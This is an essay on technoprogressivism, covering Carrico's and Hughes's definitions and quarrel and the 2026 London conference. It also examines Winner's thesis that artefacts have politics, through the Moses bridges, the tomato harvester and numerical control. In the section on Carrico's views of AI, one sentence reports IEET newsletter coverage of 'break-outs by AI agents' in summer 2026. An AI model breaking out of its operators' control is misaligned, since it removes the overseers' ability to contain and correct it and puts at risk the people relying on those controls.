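# Technoprogressivism: whether politics is built into technologies and how they can be democratised

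## What is technoprogressivism, and where did it come from?

Technoprogressivism is a left-of-centre political position which holds that technical progress emancipates people only when democratic institutions govern it and people share its costs, risks and benefits fairly. Its supporters tend to welcome automation, genetic medicine and artificial intelligence, but they do not trust markets or engineers to spread the gains on their own. Dale Carrico, then a doctoral candidate in rhetoric at the University of California, Berkeley, brought the word into political use in 2004. Today it is used mostly by a small network around the sociologist James Hughes and the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the think tank he directs.

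Technoprogressives make two claims. The first, aimed at uncritical enthusiasts, is that new technical power does not count as progress unless its costs, risks and benefits are distributed more fairly. The second, aimed at people on the left who rely on social reform alone, is that better democracy, more education and wider rights cannot cope with the problems of a technological society unless science and engineering advance as well. Carrico set out both claims in *Technocentrism, Technophilia, and Technophobia*, a long 2005 essay on Carrico's blog, Amor Mundi. The blog's motto summarised the position: "Using Technology to Deepen Democracy, Using Democracy to Ensure Technology Benefits Us All."

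What counts as progress is a question of values that no experiment will settle, but whether reform needs new technology is a question of fact, and the answer probably varies from problem to problem. Carrico calls it a truism that the technical means to end poverty and illiteracy have existed since the eighteenth century, and blames archaic social forms and an antidemocratic political will for the failure to use them. That example supports the point about distribution well but the point about technology less, since a problem that people could have solved two centuries ago does not need a new invention. Carrico's better examples of the need for new technology are clean energy cheap enough for poor countries to skip fossil fuels, and microbes that engineers might design to repair the damage of extractive industry.

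Carrico's definition also assumes that technical development "should be and can be" democratic, sustainable and emancipatory under legitimate regulation. The "can" matters as much as the "should", because a programme for steering technology fairly is useless if nobody can steer it.

### The neighbouring ideas

Whether people can steer technology depends on what sort of thing it is, and there are several old, competing views. On the neutral-tool view, politics belongs to a technology's users and not to the technology itself, so the same camera can serve a film-maker or a secret police force. People who believe this will want rules about how technologies are used but will leave design to the designers. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic while society adapts. Carrico, in Amor Mundi's *The Technodevelopmental Quartet* (2007), described it as the idea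 that certain techniques, "once available, assure emancipatory or exploitative outcomes". People who accept determinism can prepare for technological change but have little reason to vote on it.

Social shaping is the view that social interests and conflicts influence which designs people build and adopt. The physicist Richard Jones gives a simple version of it in *Does transhumanism matter?*, a Soft Machines essay on Carrico's work. He notes that information technology has advanced quickly while healthcare and sustainable energy lag, and that some technologies have gone backwards. Jones attributes much of this unevenness to political and economic circumstances. He considers the belief that technology is autonomous conservative, however futuristic it sounds, because it makes whatever happens look inevitable and for the best. Uneven progress is only weak evidence for social shaping, however,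 because some problems are harder than others.

Technoprogressives need technology to be political enough that its design is worth contesting, and flexible enough that political action can change it. They have not always been clear about this. In a passage that appears in P2P Foundation's *The political critique of superlativism*, Carrico wrote that political values are not "written onto" devices, and cited the novelist William Gibson's line that the street finds its own uses for things. That is very close to the view that tools are neutral. Hughes (2026), in *Technoprogressivism as 21st-Century Social Democracy*, insists that technology is not inherently authoritarian, and also locates the power of technology billionaires partly in "the embedded rules of digital architecture". Both of Hughes's statements can be true if designs carry politics and people can redesign them. The debate over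 this claim goes back to the political theorist Langdon Winner, who asked in 1980 whether artefacts have politics.

Accelerationism and refusal are two other attitudes to technical change. Accelerationists, some on the left and some on the right, want to speed up technical or capitalist development. Hughes attacks "market accelerationism", by which he means the belief that innovation for profit corrects its own faults and benefits everyone without help. Left accelerationists see faster development as a way out of capitalism. Supporters of refusal want to reject or halt a technology, nowadays usually generative AI, instead of reforming it. Hughes calls the left's hostility to technology a "Luddite Trap" because he thinks it leaves billionaires as the only people who offer voters an exciting future.

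Transhumanism is the movement for using technology to extend human lifespan and abilities. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, describes ambitions ranging from indefinitely long lives to new senses such as echolocation. Bioconservatives oppose the technical alteration of human beings on religious, ecological or egalitarian grounds, and they come from both the right and the left. Hughes, in a passage that Carrico quotes in Amor Mundi's *James Hughes Flogs for Robot Cult* (2009), places the political theorist Francis Fukuyama and the bioethicist Leon Kass on the right, and the writers Jeremy Rifkin and Bill McKibben on the left.

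### From the extropians to Carrico

The history starts with the extropians, a group of transhumanist futurists centred in California who had little interest in redistribution. The philosopher Max More wrote their creed. According to a common but shaky account, the term "techno-progressivism" first appeared in extropian writing of 1999, as a name for removing all political, cultural, biological and psychological limits on self-realisation. But *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) uses almost the same words to define a principle called "Perpetual Progress", and none of its seven principles is called technoprogressive. An extropian may have used the word a year later, but it would have meant nearly the opposite of what it means now, since the limits to be removed might well have included taxes and regulators.

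Accounts differ on how strongly the extropians opposed government. In *The Extropian Creed*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2000) portrayed them as wanting to advance every kind of technology as fast as possible and get rid of governments along the way. More's own text is milder. He favours the rule of law, opposes "dangerous concentrations of coercive power" and is sceptical of political solutions that rest on coercion, but he treats law and government as means that may or may not serve an open society. Neither writer says who should get the benefits of technology.

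James Hughes, who taught public policy at Trinity College in Connecticut, wanted to change transhumanism's politics from inside the movement. *The Politics of Transhumanism* (Hughes, 2002) traced the movement to "white, male, affluent, American Internet culture" and described its usual politics as a militant version of that culture's libertarianism. That December, *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0* (Hughes, 2002) added attitudes to human biotechnology as a third axis, cutting across the economic and cultural axes on which people had placed themselves in the twentieth century. On this map, a transhumanist can as easily be a socialist as a libertarian, and a Green and a bishop may hold similar views on biotechnology.

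In his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg*, Hughes argued for "democratic transhumanism", in which enhancement technologies would be safe, open to everyone and subject to each person's control over their own body. That year he and the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the IEET. In Utne's *The Next Digital Divide*, which was circulating by January 2005, an interviewer introduced the new institute as an expression of two Enlightenment traditions: one of liberty, equality and collective self-government, the other of faith in reason and scientific progress.

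The definition came from Carrico, one of the institute's first fellows. In *The Trouble with "Transhumanism"*, Carrico (2004) complained that "luddite" and "transhumanist" were useless as political categories. You can't reliably infer people's views on space elevators or mass automation from their being "transhumanist" about the genetic screening of embryos, and the historical Luddites had good reason to fear for their livelihoods. Carrico instead proposed two "sensibilities". A tech-progressive supports technical development, particularly the voluntary modification of bodies and minds, provided that accountable democratic authorities ensure that costs, risks and benefits are shared fairly. A bioconservative hesitates about technical development and opposes such modification in the name of "the natural". Carrico expected most people to lean one way on some issues and the other way on the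 rest. By March 2005 another IEET writer had borrowed the definition to open *The Third Axis* (Hyink, 2005), which goes on to discuss a future in which automation takes over every kind of job.

Carrico's 2005 essay went further. It argued that technoprogressives and bioconservatives do not divide into supporters and opponents of technology, because "technology" has "no interesting political existence at that level of generality". The category includes insulin, land mines and the alphabet, so nobody can sensibly be for or against all of it. People can support or oppose particular outcomes, such as a drug trial in which the volunteers understood what they agreed to, or a surveillance system that is accountable to nobody. The right questions are then who decides, who pays, who bears the risk and who benefits. This also gave Carrico a reason to reject a third group, technophiles with a faith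 in laissez-faire, whom he called retro-futurists. He thought they resembled the bioconservatives more than either group would like. Bioconservatives treat the human body as it now is as natural and therefore beyond politics, and retro-futurists treat the market the same way.

The essay also set out a programme of basic income, universal healthcare and democratic world government, but its discussion of the body matters more for the later dispute. Carrico took the term "morphological freedom" from the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, who used it to mean the right to modify oneself as one wishes. Carrico argued that the right must protect people who decline modification as fully as those who want it, so that a deaf person who values deafness has the same standing as anyone else. Carrico also argued that people can consent freely only if they have reliable information, healthcare and an income.

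### Carrico's quarrel with the transhumanists

Signs of a split appeared before the definition did. In *The Politics of Progressive Technology Development*, posted on Amor Mundi in June 2004, Carrico admitted to having enjoyed imagining immortality, self-replicating nanomachines and the "Singularity", a sudden break in history that follows the arrival of superhuman intelligence. Carrico called these technologies "Superlative" and argued that any of them would arrive only after many stages, each with its own disputes. Thinking about the end point hardly helps with any of these stages. It makes them look trivial, and it makes advocates impatient and vulnerable to hype. Carrico gave the example of a cure for Parkinson's disease, which enthusiasts and opponents of genetic medicine both tended to treat as a step towards immortality, glorious or terrible, when patients and regulators need to know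 whether it works, what it risks and who can afford it.

At this stage the disagreement was about emphasis, and the 2005 essay still looks forward to nanoscale manufacturing and a space elevator once the political work is done. The disagreement hardened over the next few years. In November 2007 Carrico wrote on Amor Mundi that technoprogressive politics would never become a tribe, a party or a subculture, that "all technoprogressives are just progressives", and that nobody had to join a "Robot Cult" to campaign for open access to knowledge or a basic income. He often used "Robot Cult" as a name for organised transhumanism.

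Carrico answered Hughes most fully on Amor Mundi in February 2009, after Hughes wrote that he and his allies now used "technoprogressivism" for "the left-of-center varieties of techno-optimism and transhumanism". Carrico accepted that Hughes was a decent democrat of the left, and recalled that the two had sat on the same panel at a basic income conference in 2005. But Carrico disputed Hughes's picture of the movement. Carrico thought only a tiny minority of transhumanists backed a basic income and many more would attack it as socialism, whereas nearly all believed in some version of the Singularity. Yet Hughes presented the basic income as part of transhumanism and the Singularity as a fringe concern. Carrico left readers to judge whether this was deception, self-deception or public relations.

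Carrico's deeper objection was to the "big tent". Hughes had praised a movement in which liberals, conservatives, anarcho-capitalists and Greens all contributed to one transhumanist vision. Carrico argued that what people fund, what they permit, what uses they think proper and even what they call a technology all depend on their politics, so a "technology politics" that ignores those differences has no content. In practice, Carrico thought, it would help whoever already held power. This objection repeats the 2005 remark, now directed at Hughes.

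The remaining charges are in the list of eight that the P2P Foundation published. Some accuse transhumanists of presenting wish-fulfilment as science and of running think tanks with fandoms that reminded Carrico of cults. Two have more political weight. Carrico held that transhumanists say ordinary people cannot understand accelerating change, and use this to excuse experts making decisions without the public. Carrico also argued that their talk of "enhancement" treats one group's idea of a better human being as an objective standard, and called this eugenicist. In *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains*, Carrico (2013) developed the second charge with everyday examples. Teaching that raises scores in compulsory examinations may weaken pupils' critical temper, and a training regime that makes someone an athlete rules out other lives that person might have led. Calling a change an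 "enhancement" therefore always leaves open whom it is for, what purpose it serves and what is lost.

Neither Carrico nor Hughes has figures to support his case. Carrico's "vanishingly small minority" is an impression, and so is Hughes's contrary claim that serious work on catastrophic risk had weakened the anti-government right within transhumanism. Later events lend Hughes some support. In November 2014, at the Transvision conference, many of the leading transhumanist organisations signed a Technoprogressive Declaration. Signing takes little effort, but organisations of militant libertarians are unlikely to have signed it. Carrico's rhetoric also hurt his case. A writer in The New Atlantis enjoyed one of his tirades but thought the phrase "Robot Cultists" mostly unfair, since biological enhancement is more typical of transhumanists than robots are, and felt that repeating it made Carrico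 sound as insular as his targets. The P2P Foundation, which promotes peer-to-peer production, found Carrico's points valid but preferred to go on working with democratically minded transhumanists.

Carrico was wrong about AI as a technology. In 2013 he mocked the idea that faster chips would bring superintelligent AI any sooner than a growing pile of sand would, and he treated the whole subject as a distraction. By October 2026 the IEET's newsletter was reporting on a summer of break-outs by AI agents and what they meant for jobs. But Carrico had also argued that if anything like the superlative technologies ever came, its politics would grow out of piecemeal struggles over each stage of development, not out of earlier debates about which future was most likely. That prediction has held up much better than his view of faster chips.

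### The movement in 2026

Today's self-described technoprogressives come from Hughes's side of the quarrel. On 19 and 20 September 2026, the IEET and London Futurists, a discussion group run by David Wood, held a free conference in London called *The Technoprogressive Opportunity*. Hughes (2026) put attendance at 140 in *IEET News*, while the London Futurists' event page shows 160. In his address, Hughes defined technoprogressivism as "a 21st-century evolution of social democracy", with the task "not to smash the machine, but to democratize it". The definition does not mention transhumanism, and Carrico would largely have accepted it in 2005.

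The programme was more mixed. The speakers included Paul Mason, the journalist who wrote *PostCapitalism*; the economist Steve Keen; and the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz. A speaker from PauseAI UK described going from aspiring researcher to activist against extinction risk, so at least one speaker was closer to wanting AI halted than democratised. Two of the nineteen scheduled talks were about defeating ageing, one of them by Aubrey de Grey, a longevity researcher whom transhumanists have long admired. Hughes's own agenda includes both public ownership of advanced AI and the "Longevity Dividend", the gains a society might make from slower ageing.

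Between conferences, the movement is active mainly on Substack, the newsletter platform. The IEET publishes its news there and runs the Technoprogressive Hub, which carries essays, interviews and the text of Hughes's address. Matteo MacDermant, who works with Hughes on policy, produces Bread and Robots, a newsletter and podcast with episodes on Marxism and transhumanism, "post-scarcity", and "deathism", the belief that trying to live longer is morally suspect. Hughes and MacDermant are also recruiting authors for a handbook on fifty policy topics and exploring a second conference, in Scotland, for 2027.

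The movement is very small. The best available measure of its size is the 140 people who attended the event, and that probably overstates it, since the event was free and Hughes describes the audience as having "many different opinions". Nobody appears to have counted members, and the movement has no party.

Far more people accept the technoprogressive argument than use the name. Lists of technoprogressive thinkers usually include Donna Haraway, whose *Cyborg Manifesto* predates the word. Trade unionists who bargain over new machinery, engineers who write free software and campaigners for public research funding commonly reason in the same way without using a label for it. Carrico made this point against the transhumanists, contrasting their card-carrying members with the "thousands upon thousands" of democratically minded people who already argued for renewable energy, safe genetic therapies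 and sound science.

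## Can a bridge or a machine carry a political choice?

Langdon Winner thought that a bridge or a machine could carry a political choice, and people who study technology still argue over his examples. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner (1980) defined politics as "arrangements of power and authority in human associations", together with what people do within them. This wide definition covers a factory owner's power over his workers and a parks commissioner's power over who can reach a beach, as well as parliaments and elections. A thing can therefore have politics in Winner's sense even if nobody voted on it.

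Winner thought that a few technologies, most clearly the atom bomb, force a particular arrangement of power on whoever adopts them. He argued that technologies are far more often flexible and that, whether or not they know it, the people who choose a design settle an issue in their community that another design would have settled differently.

Communities face two decisions about a flexible technology. They must decide whether to have it at all, as with a dam, a food additive or a supersonic airliner, and then someone must decide on its features. A power company with permission to build a line must still choose the route and the shape of the towers. Winner observed that many public disputes of the time were about adoption, and argued that the choice of features can matter just as much. Features are easiest to change at the beginning, before people have invested money, installed equipment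 and formed habits around the first version. He compared new technologies to laws, because both set a framework that later generations have to live in.

The neutral-tool view has trouble explaining this because, on that view, politics lies in how people use a thing. Winner was interested in effects that come before any use. A person who drives across an overpass excludes nobody, but its height determines which vehicles can pass under it.

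### The Long Island bridges

Robert Moses ran much of New York's public building from the 1920s to the 1970s without holding elected office. About two hundred of the overpasses above his Long Island parkways are unusually low, some with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb, too low for twelve-foot buses. Winner took his account from *The Power Broker*, Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, and wrote that Moses chose the height to keep buses off the parkways. Poor and black New Yorkers mostly travelled by public transport, so low bridges would help keep them away from Jones Beach, the public park Moses had created on the shore. Moses also vetoed a plan to extend the Long Island Railroad to the beach.

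The story became the standard illustration of politics in technology. The German sociologist Bernward Joerges counted 151 journal citations of Winner's essay by 1998, and in *Do Politics have Artefacts?* (1999) he called the story counterfactual.

He started with Caro's sources. The evidence for Moses's motive came from two interviews recorded decades after the events, and Joerges found no earlier source. Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, said that Moses told him to build the bridges too low for buses. Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, told Caro that he had noticed a low bridge while driving, bought a yardstick, measured eleven feet at the kerb of the next one and known at once what Moses had done. But Koppelman inferred the motive from the height rather than hearing it from Moses, and the reason for the height is the point in dispute, so the case for a deliberate scheme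 depends on Shapiro.

Joerges then noted that American parkways generally excluded buses, lorries and other commercial traffic. Nineteenth-century planners had thought of parkways as long, thin parks for people in carriages, and their successors kept the ban when cars arrived. Joerges knew of one exception from the period, the road from Washington to George Washington's house at Mount Vernon, which admitted buses after a long fight. On this account Moses could hardly have allowed buses on his parkways, and he had no reason to pay for taller bridges. American engineers who corresponded with Joerges gave him the same explanation.

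His last point was that Black New Yorkers could get to the beaches without using a parkway. Trains had run to Long Island since 1877, and ordinary roads ran beside and across the parkways. Yet Jones Beach stayed white, which suggests that the bridges were not what kept Black New Yorkers away. Fares were one obstacle. In 1951 Moses told the mayor that a one-way fare of 80 cents was driving low-income families to the crowded beach at Coney Island.

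The argument from the rules is less decisive than it looks, because a ban and low bridges can be part of the same policy. In an interview reported in the blog post *Robert Moses Is A Racist Whatever* (2022), Caro recalled Shapiro saying that Moses did not want poor people, particularly poor people of colour, to use Jones Beach, and so had a law passed against buses on the parkways. If that is right, the bridges were a safeguard, since a later legislature could repeal a ban much more easily than it could raise two hundred overpasses. But this account again depends on Caro's memory of what Shapiro said, and it is hard to reconcile with the evidence that the ban was a national custom older than the motor car.

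Measurements slightly support Caro's account. Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell University, had long doubted the story. In 2017 he compared the clearances of the twenty original overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway with those of twenty overpasses on other parkways of the period. Moses's were substantially lower, and Campanella concluded that Shapiro appeared to be right. A Washington Post article, excerpted in History News Network's *Fact Check*, reports the comparison. Campanella's finding contradicts Joerges's statement that Moses did nothing on Long Island that other parks commissioners were not doing.

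However, lower bridges are also cheaper. The same article quotes Kenneth Jackson, a historian at Columbia University, who says that Arnold Vollmer, the landscape architect in charge of the bridges' design, attributed their height to cost. The other parkways probably would not have let a bus through either. According to Route Fifty's *New York State 'Bridge Strikes' Prompt New Detection Systems* (2015), stone arch bridges on the parkways of the lower Hudson Valley tend to clear between eight and eleven feet, too low for a twelve-foot bus. Campanella's figures show that Moses built lower bridges than his contemporaries, but they don't explain why, and the difference may not have kept out any buses.

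Buses did reach the beach by other roads. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, cites a 1937 timetable from the North Shore Bus Company with several daily routes from Flushing, in Queens, to Jones Beach. The timetable doesn't show how full the buses were or who could afford the fare, but it does rule out the versions of the story in which people without cars could not get there. The New-York Historical Society's more careful version, in which people without cars faced a long journey over local roads, seems right. Whatever Moses intended, the parkways gave a fast route to a public beach only to people with cars.

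### Whether anyone can settle the story

The British sociologists of science Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper answered Joerges in the same issue of the journal. Their article, *Do artefacts have ambivalence?* (Woolgar and Cooper, 1999), ended with a bus timetable. Berry (2015) recalled on a mailing list for historians of computing that they had talked to the editor about publishing the timetable alone as "the shortest definitive refutation ever published".

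But Woolgar and Cooper refused to conclude that Moses was innocent. Woolgar had objected in 1991 that Winner picked one effect of the bridges and treated it as settled, when the effects of a technology are always open to dispute. He and Cooper now made the same objection to Joerges. They argued that nobody could establish Moses's true intentions, and that the story was an urban legend that would keep spreading and changing whatever historians found. They held that artefacts are ambivalent by nature. They also wrote that Winner's bridge story was itself a barrier, meant to stop people like them from getting their arguments past.

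Joerges (1999), in *Scams cannot be busted*, replied that his argument had never depended on what Moses intended. He admitted that he had deliberately chosen historians who were kinder to Moses, and that someone else could tell the story differently again. This was a considerable retreat, since he had earlier called the story counterfactual. He still maintained that teachers should be careful with parables, and that Winner's theory was doubtful for any artefact, not only low bridges. He also denied that the tale was an urban legend, because it has a known author and documents, which urban legends lack. He added that ambivalence is not much use to anyone who has to decide with politicians and experts what to do about an actual bridge.

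Joerges expected people to cite the bridge story less. Woolgar and Cooper, who expected it to persist, were closer to the truth. Pete Buttigieg repeated it as US transportation secretary, which prompted the Washington Post to check it. Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026) also use the bridges as a main example in *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?*, where they want philosophers to look beyond the direct effects of single objects to how technology shapes the world people share.

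Woolgar and Cooper are probably right that Moses's motives cannot be known unless new evidence, such as a letter, turns up. But not everything about the bridges is open to interpretation. Their clearance can be measured, and a twelve-foot bus will not fit under a nine-foot arch. The leaflet *Stay Off Parkways* (2020) still warns drivers that New York's parkway bridges are too low for buses. Winner had already objected to this style of argument in a 1993 paper. According to AcaWiki's summary, *Upon opening the black box and finding it empty*, he held that scholars who set aside all questions about interests are taking a political position that leaves existing injustices undisturbed.

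Bruno Latour, the French sociologist of science, objected on different grounds in *Which politics for which artifacts?* (2004), an editorial for the architecture magazine Domus. His main point was that designers lose control of what they make. The architects of his own nineteenth-century apartment building in Paris gave it a steep back staircase so that servants would not meet the owners. The servants have gone, and the students who now rent the attic rooms climb six storeys while the owners take the lift. Latour agreed that designers steer behaviour through objects, as they do with a speed bump outside a school, and that Moses meant to keep lorries off the parkways. But he thought that anyone who moved from there to "whites only" was jumping into conspiracy theory.

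The staircase shows, as Latour argued, how hard it is to infer a designer's intention from a design, but it also supports Winner's argument more than Latour allowed. Nobody planned to burden students, yet the poorer residents still have to climb the stairs because of a decision about servants made more than a century ago.

### A better case of intention

Cyrus McCormick II's Chicago foundry is a better example of the deliberate political use of a machine than the Long Island bridges. In the mid-1880s McCormick, who made reaping machines, installed new and largely untested pneumatic moulding machines there at an estimated cost of $500,000. He was fighting the National Union of Iron Molders at the time, and the historian Robert Ozanne, whom Winner followed, found that he wanted to "weed out the bad element among the men", meaning the skilled moulders who had organised the union. Unskilled workers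 ran the new machines and produced worse castings at a higher cost. McCormick abandoned the machines after three years, by which time the union had been destroyed.

The bad castings do not prove much, since a manufacturer can buy an untested machine in good faith and be disappointed. The main evidence is McCormick's own words, which are stronger evidence than anything historians have about the bridges.

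But the case is a less clear example of politics in a design than Winner's readers tend to assume. McCormick chose to buy the machine, and there is no sign that anybody designed it with unions in mind. A foundry with no labour dispute could have bought the same equipment for ordinary reasons. A defender of the neutral-tool view could therefore say that McCormick simply used a tool as a weapon. That is half right. He could use it that way only because it let a firm make castings without skilled moulders, as it would have in any foundry. How much harm this did depended on who owned the foundry and what the moulders could bargain for. The machine's political effect lasted after McCormick had got rid of it, whereas a bridge keeps buses out only as long as it stands.

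### Harm that nobody planned

Winner knew that his first examples sounded "almost conspiratorial", and he did not want his argument to depend on people meaning harm. His next example was the 1970s movement of disabled Americans, which pointed out that many ordinary things, including buses, buildings, pavements and plumbing, stopped disabled people from moving about freely and so shut them out of public life. Winner thought designers had mostly neglected them and had seldom meant to exclude them. After the movement made this exclusion a public issue, engineers and architects began to redesign and rebuild.

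Buildings that shut out wheelchair users are a stronger case than the bridges, though far fewer people cite them. Anyone can check the effect by trying to get a wheelchair up a flight of steps. Ramps and wider doors were familiar alternatives, and often cheap. The case also counts against Joerges's view that the power of buildings lies in the rights people recognise over them, such as who owns a place and who may enter it, and only rarely in their shape. His view fits the parkways well, because the ban on buses probably did more than the bridges. But it doesn't fit a town hall with steps at every entrance, where a wheelchair user may have every legal right to enter and still be unable to get in.

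Longo and Coeckelbergh report a distinction by the sociologist Jenny Davis between artefacts that demand or refuse an action and those that merely request, encourage, discourage or allow it. Davis notes that which of these applies depends on the person. On this scheme, a low bridge allows cars and refuses buses, while a flight of steps refuses a wheelchair, discourages a parent with a pram and allows nearly everyone else. This is more useful than asking whether a thing "is political", which invites a yes or a no. Longo and Coeckelbergh also mention the philosopher Robert Rosenberger's example of benches whose armrests stop homeless people from lying down. The intention is easy to guess, although armrests also help old people to stand up, and a council can always give that as its reason for buying them.

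### The tomato harvester

Winner's most important case is the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California worked on from the late 1940s onwards. It cuts the plants, shakes off the fruit and collects the whole crop in one pass, whereas pickers used to go through a field three or four times. Plant breeders developed tomatoes tough enough to stand the handling, but Winner notes that they tasted worse. The machine saved growers about five to seven dollars a ton.

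Each machine cost more than $50,000, so it suited large farms. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, but the 600 grew considerably more tomatoes. By the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Lawyers for a group of farmworkers and others sued the university, arguing that it was spending tax money on research that helped a handful of private interests and hurt farmworkers, small farmers and consumers. The university answered that accepting this argument would mean giving up all research with a practical application.

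Nobody accused the inventors of plotting to concentrate the industry, and William Friedland and Amy Barton, who studied the controversy, specifically cleared them of wanting to. Winner argued that the technological deck had been "stacked" long beforehand, because agricultural research at American public universities had favoured big agribusiness for decades. Its engineers had therefore chosen to solve the problems of large growers.

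The university had a point, since almost any useful invention puts somebody out of work. But the farmworkers were asking whom public research should serve, not whether it should exist. The economists Andrew Schmitz and David Seckler, whose 1970 study Winner cites for the savings, calculated that the gains were large enough to compensate the displaced pickers for their lost wages and still leave society much better off, but nobody paid the pickers. For a technoprogressive this is the most important fact in the case, because it suggests keeping the machine and sharing the money.

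The history of US immigration policy raises a serious objection to Winner's account of the lost jobs. Between 1942 and 1964 the bracero programme brought Mexican labourers to American farms on temporary contracts. The US government ended it in the hope of raising American farmworkers' wages. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, compared states that had relied heavily on braceros with states that had hired few or none. Farm wages rose no faster in the states that lost the most workers. Growers adopted machines where suitable ones existed and otherwise cut back the crop. California's tomato growers had made little use of the harvester while they could hire braceros, but by the end of the 1960s they were using it for nearly all tomatoes sent to canneries.

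So Winner was too quick to describe the 32,000 lost jobs as a direct result of mechanisation. The harvester let growers do without the pickers, but a decision in Washington made them want to. Even without the machine, many of the jobs would probably have gone, because growers would have planted fewer tomatoes. This is a good example of social shaping, since the invention was available for several years and politics determined when it spread.

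The bracero study is a much weaker defence of the design. A labour shortage explains why growers wanted a machine, but not why the only one available was too expensive for a small farm to justify buying. Tomato growers also had a machine available because public researchers had spent years developing it, while growers of some other crops had none. The design continued to matter after farmers adopted the harvester. Early harvesters carried workers who sorted the fruit as the machine moved, and those jobs also began to disappear when manufacturers added electronic sorters. Winner cites the sorters as an example of a change in features that shifted the balance of wealth and power in the industry even though the basic machine stayed the same.

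### Two ways to automate a machine tool

The cases so far lack a good comparison. There was no otherwise identical Long Island with higher bridges, and nobody developed a small harvester alongside the large one. David Noble, a historian of technology, studied a case closer to an experiment: the automation of machine tools, the lathes and milling machines that cut metal into parts. Winner described Noble's research while it was in progress, and Noble later published it at length in *Forces of Production* (1984).

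Engineers in the late 1940s wanted machine tools that could follow stored instructions, so that a factory could make small batches of different parts without a machinist guiding every cut. They developed two systems, record-playback and numerical control. In both, a tape controls the motors that move the cutting tool, and Winner notes that the electronic and mechanical components were much the same. The systems differ in how the instructions get onto the tape.

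With record-playback, a skilled machinist makes the first part by hand while the equipment records the movements. The machine can then repeat them any number of times. The firm needs a machinist again whenever it wants to make a new kind of part or replace a faulty tape.

With numerical control, a programmer in an office converts an engineering drawing into a list of positions and cutting speeds and puts these on the tape. The operator on the shop floor loads the metal, starts the machine and watches it. The instructions no longer come from the machinist's knowledge of how to cut metal, and management can set the pace of work from the office.

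Both systems make parts automatically, but they give bargaining power to different people. Under record-playback, a firm that quarrels with its machinists cannot easily get new tapes. Under numerical control it can, at least in principle, hire less skilled operators and pay them less. Numerical control won, and Noble argued that this was not simply because it was the better technology. The US Air Force paid for its development at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and later bought machines for its contractors, while managers liked the idea of taking control of production away from the shop floor. Companies that had a working record-playback system did little with it.

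Numerical control had a real technical advantage over recording for some aircraft parts. The Air Force wanted complex curves that were very hard to cut by hand, and a recording can only repeat what a machinist's hands have already done. Noble's argument is much stronger for the ordinary parts that most workshops made, where either system would have worked. The design moved power towards the office but did not guarantee that it would stay there. Tapes contained errors and tools wore down, so many firms still needed skilled people beside the machine, and unions could bargain over who wrote the programs.

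Even with these qualifications, machine tools are better evidence for Winner's thesis than the bridges are. Two designs were feasible for the same job, the choice between them predictably affected who gained, and there is a record of who paid for the chosen design.

### Intention, effect and foreseeable bias

Much of the dispute over the bridges comes from confusing three claims: that a designer meant to harm or control a group, that a design does so whatever the designer meant, and that a design was bound to favour some people over others, which those who chose it could have known if they had looked.

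The claim about intention is the hardest to prove and the least useful. It holds for McCormick, remains open for Moses, and is false for the harvester as far as anyone knows. It also turns a political question into a biographical one. History News Network's *Robert Moses is Dead* argues that treating Moses as a bogeyman keeps planners from understanding racism. Joerges quotes the writer Robert Fitch, who goes further, saying that a business-backed planning association had drawn nearly all of Moses's highways and bridges by 1929, and that Moses "simply poured the concrete on the dotted lines". If Fitch is even partly right, Moses's motives would not explain what was built on Long Island.

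The claim that objects have political effects is easy to support, but those effects rarely come from the object alone. How the overpasses affected a family without a car also depended on the ban on buses, the missing railway line, the fare and the other roads. Woolgar was right to distrust anyone who picks out a single effect and attributes it to the structure itself.

The claim that holds up best is that some technologies are foreseeably biased. To establish such a bias, a critic has to show that another workable design or arrangement was available at the time, that the chosen one would predictably leave an identifiable group worse off, and that someone had the power to choose. Inaccessible buildings easily meet these conditions, and numerical control meets them for ordinary parts. The harvester partly meets them. Its cost was bound to favour large farms, but nobody has shown that engineers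 could have made a cheap one that worked. The bridges meet them as a way of excluding buses, which any engineer could have predicted from the dimensions, but not as a way of keeping black people off a beach that they could reach by other roads.

This version requires Winner's readers to accept less than the parable did, and it is enough for the technoprogressive argument. If a group will predictably lose from a design, that is a reason to consult its members before the money is spent, even without proof of malice. Not every design needs a public vote, though, because the public has limited time and most choices between two workable designs, such as the thread on a screw or the colour of a tractor, have little effect on who holds power.

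### Who owns the machine

Winner's examples are mostly about shape and features, and he says less about property. Kean Birch, who works on science and political economy at York University in Toronto, thinks the economic side needs its own analysis. In *Do artefacts have political economy?*, Birch (2024) sorted artefacts much as Winner had. Some, including Moses's bridges, have designs that lock people into a particular economic order. Others are compatible with such an order, either strongly, so that the order is inherent in the technology, as with advertising technology, or more loosely, as with AI. The journal article, *Do Artifacts Have Political Economy?*, followed in August 2025.

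Birch presented the argument in a conference session on "assetization", the turning of things into assets that people hold for the income they will bring. His argument adds the question of who collects the income from a machine to the questions of who can use it and whom its shape excludes. Twenty small growers could in principle have owned a harvester through a cooperative, or hired one by the day from a contractor. The machine and its price would have been the same, but fewer of those growers might have had to sell up. Some of what Winner blamed on the harvester's size and cost was therefore due to how farmers owned and financed equipment.

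Designers often take ownership as given, which is also a political choice. Reiber (2026), in *Working towards a dialectical understanding of the political ideology within technological projects*, examined a research programme that uses algorithms to share out housing and jobs more fairly. Its founders wanted better access for poor people, but they accepted housing as something that owners hold and trade on a market, so they looked for better ways to ration it without questioning its ownership. The paper is short and covers one programme, but the habit it describes is common among engineers, who usually have no say over who will own what they build.

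Moses understood ownership well. His power came from large bridges such as the Triborough, a toll bridge linking Manhattan to other boroughs, rather than from the low bridges that made him notorious among academics. Joerges mentions in a footnote that Moses used the toll money to pay for one project after another across New York, and so largely escaped the control of the city's elected representatives.

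## Do some technologies demand a particular kind of society?

Moses could have built higher bridges, and McCormick could have kept his skilled moulders. Winner called the few technologies that leave no such choice inherently political, because redesigning them does not change the arrangement of power that comes with them. Technoprogressives want to keep machines and change who controls them, so their programme fails for any inherently political technology.

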